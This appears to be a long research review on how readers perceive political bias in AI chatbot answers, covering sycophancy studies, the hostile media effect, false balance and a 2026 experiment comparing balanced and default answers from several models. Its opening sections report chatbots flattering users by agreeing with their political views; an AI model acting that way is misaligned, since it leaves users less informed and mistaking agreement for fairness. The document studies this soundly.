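### Personal advice and political opinions

Much of the other evidence on sycophancy also concerns private life. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, analysed 12,766 conversations from five further experiments, all about how sycophantic AI affects people's approach to close relationships. In a quarrel with a partner, the user's character is at stake and the chatbot has only the user's account. Political questions have well-known opposing camps, and people can usually hear that there is an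 argument against their view on tariffs without feeling accused. The gain in trust from personal advice is therefore a poor guide to how large a gain to expect from political answers.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) makes it more plausible that agreement raises trust in political settings too. In its experiment, 1,000 participants interacted with assistants that took on particular opinions and personality traits. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality had weak effects or none, and introverts trusted introverted assistants less. If people simply liked similarity, both kinds of match would have helped, so shared opinions seem to matter in their own right. But preferring like-minded assistants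 to others is different from preferring them to balanced ones.

### Preferring a chatbot and learning from it

Hall accepts part of this view. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* he cites research finding that users prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. He gives no details of the experiments, so the claim that users end up less informed is hard to assess from his essay. Eder and colleagues' results are consistent with the claim about preference.

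Economic theory suggests how both could be true. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses an AI adviser that has more information than the user and an incentive both to be accurate and to make the user feel well served. Its advice therefore tilts towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand the incentive can correct for the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the incentive mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how many real users belong to each group, but participants who called an agreeable chatbot unbiased look more like the second.

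Hall reconciles the preference for agreement with his own survey by suggesting that people may want neutral answers on reflection but still be drawn, in the moment, to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. *Designed to Agree* reports a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI. This fits Hall's suggestion about what people want on reflection, but the survey was about mental health, and people can sincerely ask for criticism without enjoying it. Hall's respondents compared short essays as outside judges, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants had just told a chatbot their opinion and heard it either supported or challenged. If Hall's distinction is right, the two groups could have sincerely given opposite verdicts on the same chatbot.

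## The view that balanced answers are themselves seen as biased

A balanced answer gives half its space to the reader's opponents, so someone who sees bias in a chatbot that contradicts her may also see it in a balanced one. There are two reasons to expect this from people on both sides of an issue. First, people with strong convictions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Second, some balanced answers are faulty, and readers are right to object when an answer presents two positions as comparable although the evidence or the moral case strongly favours one. This is called false balance. A developer will probably leave the answer alone if he attributes a complaint to the hostile media effect, but rewrite it if he accepts that the balance is false.

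### Two audiences for the same broadcasts

In public disputes, partisans often complain that balanced news reports favour their opponents. This hostile media effect is puzzling because people usually find support for their opinions in mixed evidence, so they might be expected to think that a balanced report supports them. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, which disagreed about whether executions deter murder. Each group accepted the study that supported its view and looked for flaws in the other, and the groups ended up further apart in their opinions.

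Vallone, Ross and Lepper investigated this apparent exception in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They first surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone, three days before the 1980 presidential election. About two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it had hurt their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific newspaper and magazine articles, and this pattern did not appear. Few of these participants still felt strongly about either candidate, so the researchers looked for a more bitter dispute.

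They found one in the massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps in September 1982. Lebanese Christian militiamen had entered the camps after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed fiercely about Israel's responsibility. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students six segments of American network news about the massacre, 36 minutes in total. Of these students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Their average responses were as follows:

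| What students reported | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both partisan groups thought the broadcasts favoured the other side. One explanation is that they judged the same content by different standards, so they could agree about everything the broadcasts contained and still both see bias. Ross later told the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will say that someone who calls it grey is biased.

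But the students disagreed about what the broadcasts contained. Pro-Arab students remembered more favourable than unfavourable references to Israel, and pro-Israeli students remembered the reverse. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. Different standards alone do not easily explain this expectation, because people who think the truth is obviously on their side would expect an open-minded viewer of mixed evidence to notice it. When Vallone and colleagues statistically controlled for the content that students reported, the groups' ratings of bias still differed, which suggests that both standards and perception contributed.

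Students who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, perhaps because they knew more facts that the broadcasts had left out. But these students also tended to be more emotionally involved (the two ratings correlated at 0.74), so the experiment couldn't cleanly separate the effects of knowledge and emotional involvement.

Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the broadcasts were fair. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, although the better-informed neutral students fell about midway between the two sides. One side's complaint may therefore have been partly justified. But because everyone watched the same footage, the difference between the groups must have come from the viewers. The researchers suspected that referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators face similar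 accusations, and a chatbot that sets out two sides of a dispute is in much the same position.

### How large the effect is

*The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies. It included only experiments in which two opposed groups rated the same material on a scale from biased towards one side to biased towards the other. The groups' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 68% chance that a randomly chosen member of one group will rate the material as more hostile to that group than a randomly chosen opponent will, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

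An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies by Hansen and Kim (2011) found a correlation of 0.296 between which side people were on and how much bias they saw. Krismer criticises its statistical methods, but if the two sides are equal in size, the correlation converts to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations, which is close to Krismer's own figure. Krismer found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the average. He also found that the effect did not differ significantly with how involved people were in the issue, which makes it less certain that weak feelings explain the failed studies after the 1980 election.

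These averages include two different reactions. In the Beirut experiment, each side thought the coverage favoured the other. In the relative hostile media effect, both sides agree on the direction of the slant, but the side it disadvantages sees it as stronger than the other side does. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found the second pattern. Democrats and Republicans both saw most models as left-leaning, and Republicans saw a stronger lean.

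A simple formula can produce both reactions. On the earlier line from −1 to +1, now running from Democratic to Republican, suppose that a reader at *r* perceives an answer at *a* to be at *a* − *kr*. The number *k* measures how far her own opinion pushes the answer away from her. With *k* = 0.25, two invented readers would perceive three answers like this:

| Answer's position, *a* | Perceived by a Democrat at −0.8 | Perceived by a Republican at +0.8 |
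|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (leans Democratic) | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0 (balanced) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| +0.2 (leans slightly Republican) | +0.4 | 0 |

Both readers say the first answer leans Democratic, but each says the balanced answer leans towards the other party. The only answer that seems neutral to the Republican leans slightly Republican. In this model, a developer who adjusted answers until each user stopped complaining of bias would give different answers to Democrats and Republicans.

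The effect also makes equal ratings from the two sides harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues found that their balanced answers won similar approval from both sides, but ratings can also be similar because both sides are equally annoyed. Researchers need to look at the level of approval as well as the difference between the sides.

### News credited to a machine

People might be less suspicious of a machine than of a journalist, since a machine has no party membership or career to protect. Researchers call this the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people treat a machine's output as more objective and accurate than a person's. Researchers can test it by giving everyone the same article and changing only the stated author.

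*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two preregistered American experiments with 1,197 participants in total. Participants read a news article about gun regulation, which the researchers attributed to a human journalist, an AI system or the two working together. In both experiments, people saw less hostility towards their own side when they believed AI had generated the article.

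People don't necessarily trust a source more when they consider it less biased. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, people considered AI journalists less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more. Someone can believe that a machine is impartial and still doubt its competence. Partisans can also still judge the same headlines differently when they believe an algorithm wrote them.

These results give some reason to expect that readers will react with less hostility to a balanced answer from a chatbot than to the same words in a newspaper. But chatbot users already know they are reading a machine's output, so developers can't gain anything further by labelling it. Any advantage also depends on people continuing to think of AI as politically neutral.

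### A warning about ChatGPT's politics

Politicians and activists in the United States now give people reasons to doubt that AI is neutral. President Trump has called AI "woke", and some left-wing organisers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such accusations affect conversations with the chatbot. Their preregistered experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 American participants.

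Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

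- a blank waiting screen;
- a general caution that AI systems can have biases despite their developers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed;
- a stronger version of that warning, with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

For Republicans, the strongest warning was that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden; for Democrats, it was that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. All of these statements were true, but the selection gave the two parties opposite impressions of the same product.

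After the conversation, participants said whether they thought ChatGPT had a political bias. Among those who had seen the blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made this belief more common among Democrats and Republicans, even though the model and its instructions stayed the same. The difference between the parties was then no longer statistically significant.

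The partisan warnings also made the model less persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning thus reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also lowered the share of participants who completely abandoned their original belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution made almost no difference, which suggests that people reacted to being told the chatbot was on the other side rather than to the idea that AI can be biased.

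Participants who saw the stronger warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more. They were somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their political and economic opinions again (a drop of 0.20 standard deviations), and their general trust in chatbots fell by 0.10. These changes are small, but they followed a single screen of text. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans in how much the warnings reduced persuasion.

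It can be reasonable to discount a source after learning that it favours the other side, so weaker persuasion isn't evidence of irrationality. The bias ratings may also overstate what participants believed, because some may have repeated what the researchers had just told them. The wording of the replies also varied, since the model responded to what each person wrote. Most importantly for balanced answers, this chatbot's replies were meant to change people's minds. A warning could matter less when the text includes the reader's own side, or it could lead her to look for tricks in how the model presents that side. The experiment does show that people may rate a system as biased because of its reputation, and rewriting its answers may not fix this.

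The wording of a text can still affect how readers judge it. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had language models revise opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. When the models only replaced emotive words with milder ones, 179 Republicans found the headlines no more trustworthy or complete and were no more willing to consider the views in them. In a second experiment, the models changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures. This suggests that perceived bias does not come entirely from readers' political identity.

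Liberals did not react against the revised headlines, although Feroz and Kunst had thought liberals might see them as watered down or as drawing a false equivalence. Three of the six language models that the researchers used to simulate readers wrongly predicted this reaction. Developers therefore have good reason to ask people whether an answer seems biased, rather than rely on simulated readers.

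### False balance

Some readers who object to a balanced answer would accept Ross's point about black, white and grey, but reply that sometimes the world really is black. The Washington Post notes that partisans consider it wrong to give both sides equal weight when their own side is right. From their point of view, the answer misrepresents the dispute, whether or not anyone complains. A few participants in the study by Stray and colleagues made this kind of complaint.

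Critics made similar objections to neutrality in broadcasting. From 1949 until 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting viewpoints. Hall writes in Free Systems that critics blamed the rule for leading stations to avoid contentious subjects for fear of having to give time to everyone with an opinion. He also describes the more general criticisms that neutrality can give fringe views as much time as well-supported ones and can protect the status quo by making new ideas seem less acceptable than established ones.

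Giving opposing views equal space can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. Suppose 19 out of 20 specialists accept a claim and one rejects it. An answer could describe both views accurately in a paragraph each, but a reader who took the space given to each view as a guide to expert opinion would conclude that specialists were evenly split. Dividing the space in exact proportion to support would be impractical, because the dissenting view would get about seven words of a 150-word answer. The answer could instead say that almost all specialists accept the claim, then explain why one does not. It would then not be strictly balanced, because it would tell the reader which view has the better support.

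Critics also object on moral grounds that when one group has long mistreated another, treating their claims symmetrically may help preserve the mistreatment. Stray and colleagues offer several replies. One is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and giving equal weight to each side's approval gives each member of the smaller side more influence. Another is that people disagree about which side has more power, so a model that corrected for power would first have to take a position in that dispute. These replies are strongest when both sides have a reasonable case, which critics of false balance deny in the worst examples.

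Hall criticises an extreme example, in which Gemini was asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm. It replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed this particular response.

Gemini's reply looked balanced because it presented two candidates and gave no verdict, but there was no real controversy to represent. "Hitler" would count as a correct answer under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, because the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. An answer that treats the alternative as a serious contender therefore misrepresents what people think, in addition to its moral failings.

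### Deciding what counts as settled

Hall answers the false-balance objection by limiting neutrality to open questions and saying that models should state settled conclusions directly. On open questions, he wants them to explain the trade-offs, admit uncertainty and describe the main perspectives well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". As the term is usually used, a description passes if people who hold the view can't tell that an outsider wrote it.

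This rule would prevent many bad answers, but the Gemini episode shows that it can't depend on a simple division between facts and values. How much harm someone did to society is partly a moral judgement, yet the answer in Hitler's case is as settled as many scientific findings. Experts also remain divided on some factual questions. Developers would therefore have to ask whether a question is seriously contested rather than whether it is factual.

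Economic policy is a harder test. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose beliefs that did not all suit the same party. Under Hall's rule, if a model treated the economists' consensus as settled, many Republicans would read that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, and many Democrats would read that rent control harms the housing supply. Each group might see that answer as partisan. If the model gave balanced answers to both questions instead, economists could fairly accuse it of false balance. But participants in both parties moved towards the economists' view when they hadn't seen a partisan warning, so people will at least sometimes accept correction on a politically charged question.

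Hall acknowledges that it is "enormously difficult" to decide which questions the evidence has settled. He wants developers to document when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty, and to test whether it can separate factual claims from moral ones. Outside organisations could check this documentation, but Hall doesn't want them to dictate how each company resolves the underlying questions, because he fears a monoculture in which experts decide what counts as truth. His proposal would make a company's judgements easier to inspect, but it would not stop people from regarding them as biased, because someone who believes a settled question is still open will see a direct answer as taking sides.

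### Whether readers would punish misleading arguments

Stray and colleagues propose relying on readers instead. They define the ideal neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They mainly studied questions of value, such as whether the government should tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They doubt that anyone can separate the two completely, because people's values influence which sources they find credible, and facts about a policy's consequences can change people's values.

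The researchers expect that, because of the hostile media effect, strengthening the arguments for one side will probably make its opponents see the answer as less fair. A developer could reduce these complaints by weakening the arguments, but that would be unfair, so Stray and colleagues want the strongest honest case for each side. They expect readers to disapprove of weak arguments for their own position and misleading arguments for the other. If so, a developer seeking equal approval from both sides would have a reason to remove misleading arguments. The researchers point to evidence that a similar partisan process works in crowdsourced fact-checking, but leave its effect on AI answers to future work.

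Whether it would work depends on how much a misleading claim pleases one side and annoys the other. Suppose that an honest balanced answer has an approval score of 0.70 from both sides. Adding an appealing falsehood to one side's paragraph raises that side's approval by 0.06, but lowers the other's by only 0.02 because few opponents recognise it as false. The developer then restores the balance by adding an equally appealing falsehood for the other side:

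| Version of the answer | Approval from side A | Approval from side B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Falsehood that favours A | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| One falsehood for each side | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The version with two falsehoods scores higher than the honest one, and approval is still equal on both sides. If each falsehood had instead raised approval by 0.02 on the side it favored and lowered it by 0.06 on the other, the final scores would have been 0.66 and the honest answer would have scored higher. In this example, readers rate the honest answer higher only if a falsehood lowers approval among opponents more than it raises approval among supporters.

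In the 1979 death penalty experiment, people examined unwelcome evidence closely and found real weaknesses in it, which gives some reason for optimism. But they were looking for reasons to reject the evidence, and readers who do this may also give low ratings to sound arguments from the other side. A developer who followed their ratings might remove good arguments along with bad ones.

Stray and colleagues' proposal for which views an answer should include creates a further difficulty. They suggest dividing a population of *n* people into *k* positions, so that any group of at least *n/k* people with sufficiently similar opinions is represented. With 1,000 people and five positions, a group of 200 would qualify. A belief that the evidence had refuted would also qualify if enough people shared it, as it would under Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. Stray and colleagues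 defend including such views, arguing that a belief with this much support is no longer fringe and that factions excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

Under this rule, readers' disapproval would have to be the main check on false claims. Researchers could test whether that check works by adding a known falsehood to one side's paragraph in an otherwise accurate answer. They would then compare the approval the answer gained among that side's supporters with the approval it lost among their opponents.

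## How much approval a balanced answer loses to one that takes the reader's side

In a May 2026 study, Stray and colleagues tested balanced answers, which the experiments with agreeable chatbots had not included. American participants approved of balanced answers about 8% less than of answers that argued for their own side. The difference was much larger on a few issues, notably abortion.

### Questions from Reddit and readers on both sides

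Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested issues in American politics, including gun control, school vouchers and a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. For each issue, they adapted one question from opinion polls, with two opposing positions as the possible answers. They also collected ten questions per issue that someone might put to a chatbot, nearly all from Reddit. Two of the ten were neutral, such as whether the chatbot agrees with the death penalty. The rest leaned mildly or strongly towards one position. One asked why affirmative action isn't racist, and another asked people who had wanted to ban trans women from the Olympics where all those gold medals were.

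The researchers generated eight answers to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 answers. Five were default answers, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three: one for each position, and a balanced answer that merged shortened versions of those two. For the one-sided answers, the researchers told the model to state arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. They aimed to keep each answer to about 150 words or fewer, and removed bold type and headings so that formatting would not affect the ratings.

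Each of the 7,434 participants chose a position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, written in response to someone else's question. They did not see the answer's source or an alternative answer. They gave each answer seven ratings, for a total of 208,152. If opinion on the issues divided evenly, each type of answer was read about 1,900 times by people on each side, enough to make the overall averages fairly precise. On a single issue, the figure drops to about 93 per side.

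The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to get enough conservatives. Of the participants, 45% had earlier described themselves as conservative, 40% as liberal and 15% as moderate. The researchers grouped the ratings by participants' positions on each issue rather than by these labels, so the "conservative side" of an issue means everyone who chose the more conservative position on it. Most participants took the conservative side on some issues and the liberal side on others.

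### Maximum equal approval

The researchers wanted to test a definition of neutrality called maximum equal approval, which Stray (2025) first described in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Under this definition, a neutral answer is one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray based it on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views. He rejected the idea that a neutral AI should leave people's opinions unchanged, because it would then have to withhold any persuasive argument.

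The 2026 study uses approval scores instead of percentages. A score of 0.5 means that a group on average neither agrees nor disagrees with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means that it agrees. Let *Y(x)* be the set of possible answers to a question *x*, and let *s₁(x, y)* and *s₂(x, y)* be the two sides' approval scores for an answer *y*. The Pareto frontier *P(x)* contains every answer *y* in *Y(x)* for which there is no other answer *y′* with

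*s₁(x, y′)* ≥ *s₁(x, y)* and *s₂(x, y′)* ≥ *s₂(x, y)*,

where at least one side strictly prefers *y′*. Maximum equal approval, *m(x)*, is the answer on this frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

*m(x)* = arg min over *y* in *P(x)* of |*s₁(x, y)* − *s₂(x, y)*|.

The definition needs both conditions. If it required only a small gap, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. Requiring only a place on the frontier could let in an answer that argued entirely for one side, because any change that pleased the other side would lower its approval among its supporters.

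Stray and colleagues also tried two other measures of balance, the ratio of the two scores and the lower score. In theory all three measures lead to the same answer. Small changes in wording can shift approval slightly, so the researchers expect the frontier to be continuous and to cross the line where *s₁* = *s₂*. It can cross only once, because if two answers each had equal scores from both sides, the one with lower scores would not be on the frontier. In practice researchers have scores only for the answers they have tested, so they can find the best of eight answers but not the best possible one.

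Approval is also a more demanding standard than the one Stray first proposed. He wanted to ask readers whether a text fairly represented their view among others, not whether it was the text they wanted. A reader who thinks an answer represents her view well can still disapprove of it because it presents her opponents' views.

### The eight answers compared

Averaged over the 20 issues, the approval scores were as follows. The last column names an answer that did better with at least one side and no worse with the other, if there was one:

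| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | none |
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | none |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | none |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | none |
| Liberal (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | none |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | Claude default |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | GPT-5.4 default |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | Balanced |

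The answers in the top five rows form the frontier. Down these rows, conservative approval falls and liberal approval rises, so replacing any of these answers with another lowers approval on one side. For example, replacing the balanced answer with Claude's default would raise approval by 0.01 among liberals and lower it by 0.04 among conservatives. The balanced answer has the smallest gap of the five, 0.01, which makes it the answer of maximum equal approval. Claude's default has the next smallest, 0.06.

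Grok's default answer also has a gap of only 0.01, but it is not on the frontier because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher on both sides. Grok's gap is small partly because its leans on different issues cancel out in the average. The liberal side liked its answers more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and the conservative side liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. On a typical issue, Grok's answer divided the two sides considerably more than the balanced answer did, with a gap of about 0.09 compared with about 0.03. These gaps can be calculated from the average scores, because the gap on any issue equals the sum of the two sides' scores minus twice the lower one. Grok's lower score averaged 0.56, which gives 0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.09, and the balanced answer's lower score averaged 0.67. Rounding could change either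 gap by 0.02.

Later versions of Grok may have the same habit. The Decoder reports that in the *Washington Post*'s test, Grok 4.3 gave only a right-leaning position on trans rights, although its one-sided answers more often leaned left. A user who asked about several issues would get some answers slanted left and others slanted right, and might not be reassured that they were neutral on average.

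Stray and colleagues calculated the frontier separately for each issue. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the answer with maximum equal approval for 12. For the other eight, that answer was a default from GPT-5.4, Gemini or Claude. Grok's default was on the frontier for only one issue. Llama's was on it for ten, even though GPT-5.4's default beat Llama's on average.

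### The size of the loss

Readers on the conservative side rated the conservative answer 0.74 and the balanced answer 0.68, while those on the liberal side rated the liberal answer 0.75 and the balanced answer 0.69. Approval of the balanced answer was 0.06, or about 8%, lower on each side. One step on the five-point scale, such as from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", is worth 0.25, so the average loss is the same as if about one reader in four had lowered their rating by one step and the rest had kept theirs.

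This counts against both Hall's stronger claim, that people prefer neutral answers even to those that match their politics, and the idea that people want only agreement. Among both conservatives and liberals, an answer for the opposing side scored 0.27 less than an answer for the reader's own side. If approval fell steadily with an answer's distance from the reader's view, a balanced answer would have scored about halfway between the two, near 0.61. It scored 0.68 and 0.69, more than three-quarters of the way from the opposing side's score to the own side's. Readers therefore seem to have given it credit for something besides agreement, perhaps for treating their own side decently or for explaining the dispute. But this calculation assumes that approval falls at a constant rate, and readers may instead tolerate some disagreement and become annoyed only when their view is missing altogether.

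The loss was also small compared with the differences between default models. Conservatives approved of the balanced answer more than of GPT-5.4's default (0.68 against 0.60), while liberals approved of it slightly less (0.69 against 0.72). If a company with a left-leaning default switched to balanced answers, it could gain more approval from conservatives than it lost from liberals.

### Why the loss varies between issues

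On abortion, the conservative side approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the answer that took its side. On moving some police funding to social services, the liberal side approved of the balanced answer 14% less. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best joint scores reached 0.70 on school vouchers and on First Amendment protection for hate speech, and were lower on abortion and healthcare.

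The figures for single issues are much less certain than the averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 93 readers on each side for each answer, the margin of error for a loss on one issue would be about 11 percentage points. The abortion result would differ from the average by well over that margin, but the police result would not. Stray and colleagues also chose these two examples because they were large, from 40 results covering each side of each issue, and the largest of many noisy estimates tend to be overestimates.

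The researchers attribute the large losses to readers' disapproval of including the other side at all. They argue that the balanced answers can't have been biased because they always gave each side one paragraph. Their explanation is plausible for abortion, where someone who believes the procedure kills a child may not accept that there is a trade-off to discuss. But two paragraphs of equal length can differ in quality, and a weak paragraph against abortion would also have lowered conservatives' approval.

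Another difficulty with this explanation is that some of the loss may come from readers seeing less of their own side's argument, rather than from seeing the opposing one. The single-side answer could spend all 150 words on the reader's position, while the balanced answer had to fit an opening, two arguments and a closing into the same space, which probably left no more than 50 or 60 words for the reader's side. Researchers could test this by adding a 50-word answer that argued only for the reader's side. If it scored no better than the balanced answer, the opposing argument would not explain the loss.

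Answers to loaded questions also received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, whether the question was mildly or strongly loaded, and approval fell most for default answers. One possible reason is that a question such as why affirmative action isn't racist contains an accusation, and a model may annoy some readers whether it accepts, disputes or ignores it. Another is that participants, who had not asked the questions, rated an answer lower because they disliked a provocative question. Either way, a test that used only neutral survey questions would probably overstate how acceptable people find chatbots' answers to the questions asked on Reddit.

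### Approval falls more than fairness

The average loss of approval was about four times as large as the loss on fairness, which was at most 2%. Like Ruth, the invented opponent of the death penalty, many readers apparently thought the balanced answer was fair but would have preferred a different one. These readers are not accusing the model of bias, so making the answer fairer would not address their objection.

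More troublingly, readers who agreed with the single-side answers rated them at least as fair as the balanced ones. These answers presented one side's arguments as facts and left out the other side's case, so an impartial judge should have rated them much less fair. The readers may have judged whether each statement was reasonable without considering what was missing, or they may have mistaken agreement for fairness, as participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments seemed to do when they called an agreeable chatbot unbiased. Either way, a high fairness rating from one side is weak evidence that an answer is fair unless the other side also rates it highly.

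Ratings of the seven statements were strongly correlated, and all showed the same overall pattern. People generally agreed more with statements about fairness and the quality of the summary than with statements about trust and future use, with approval in the middle. Stray and colleagues conclude from the correlation between approval and future use that a neutral chatbot could be commercially viable. But people gave both ratings to the same text within a minute or so, so a generous mood could have raised both.

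### Readers' reasons

After each answer, participants had to write at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues counted an answer as liked if its seven ratings averaged 0.75 or higher, and as disliked if they averaged 0.25 or lower. With help from GPT-5, they listed 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. A smaller model then labelled every relevant comment with the reasons it contained.

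Readers liked 42% of the balanced answers and disliked 4%. They liked 37% of the default answers and disliked 7%, and they liked 34% of the single-side answers and disliked 14%. The single-side percentages combine readers who agreed with the answer and readers who opposed it, so they don't show whether readers prefer a balanced answer to one they agree with. Still, the results show that a balanced answer is a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know what the reader thinks.

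The most relevant reasons for liking an answer were:

| Reason in comments on liked answers | Default | Single-side | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Presents both sides evenly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Impartial even when it disagrees with the reader | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Agrees with the reader | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |

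Two-thirds of the readers who liked a balanced answer praised the balance itself. One reader of an answer about taxing the wealthy was pleased that it favoured neither viewpoint and kept to the point. Fewer readers praised balanced answers for clarity, which suggests that some of the lost approval may have come from fitting two arguments into a small space. Other readers wanted a verdict, including one who liked Grok's default answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately, without sugar-coating.

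Comments on the balanced answers mentioned factual accuracy about half as often as comments on the other types (13%, compared with 24% for defaults and 26% for single-side answers). Stating arguments as facts may have made the single-side answers sound better informed. If so, readers might trust balanced answers more if those answers included more evidence and fewer remarks about trade-offs, but the study did not test this.

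Readers disliked a balanced answer in only about 150 readings. In 45% of these, they complained that the answer was one-sided, and also in 45%, that it oversimplified the issue. Readers called balanced answers confusing or vague in 20% of cases, compared with 10% for default answers and 6% for single-side answers.

A model labeled 10% of the comments on disliked balanced answers, from about 15 people, as complaints of false balance. One of them wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period", and denied that the question had two sides. But Americans are divided over vouchers, and both sides gave the best answers on that issue unusually high ratings. The comment expresses certainty about the policy more than it identifies an error in the answer. Other complaints may have been better founded, but the labels are too unreliable to say how many. The model also applied the false-balance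 label to 7% of the comments on disliked answers that presented only one side, a difference of only four or five people.

### Equal approval and the hostile media effect

If the hostile media effect had dominated readers' reactions, both sides would have seen the balanced answers as slanted against them and rated them poorly. Equal scores from the two sides would not alone rule this out, because both can see bias against themselves. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002) found that union supporters and company supporters each saw neutral news about the 1997 UPS strike as biased against their own side.

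The level of approval is better evidence. Scores of 0.68 and 0.69 are closer to "agree" than to the midpoint. The balanced answers also averaged above 0.60 with both sides on each of the other statements. The researchers reversed the scale for "biased against my view", so a score above 0.60 there means that readers on average disagreed that the answer was biased against them. The most direct sign of the hostile media effect is readers who disliked a balanced answer and called it one-sided. They account for about 2% of all readings of balanced answers (45% of 4%), and some may have had good reason to complain about how the model had argued their case.

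Before the study, Stray expected lower approval on the hardest questions, suggesting that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. None of the study's 20 issues appears to have approval that low, but Gaza was not among them, and his 20% was a share of people, while the study's scores are averages. An average score of 0.60 could come from a group in which 20% strongly approve and the other 80% neither approve nor disapprove.

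Averages can also hide the readers who should show the strongest effect. Suppose that on each side 80% of readers hold their position loosely and give a balanced answer 0.75, while the other 20% hold it passionately and give it 0.40. Each side's average is 0.68, almost exactly what the study found, even though one in five readers on each side is unhappy. This matters because the angriest users are the most likely to complain, switch to another chatbot or campaign against one.

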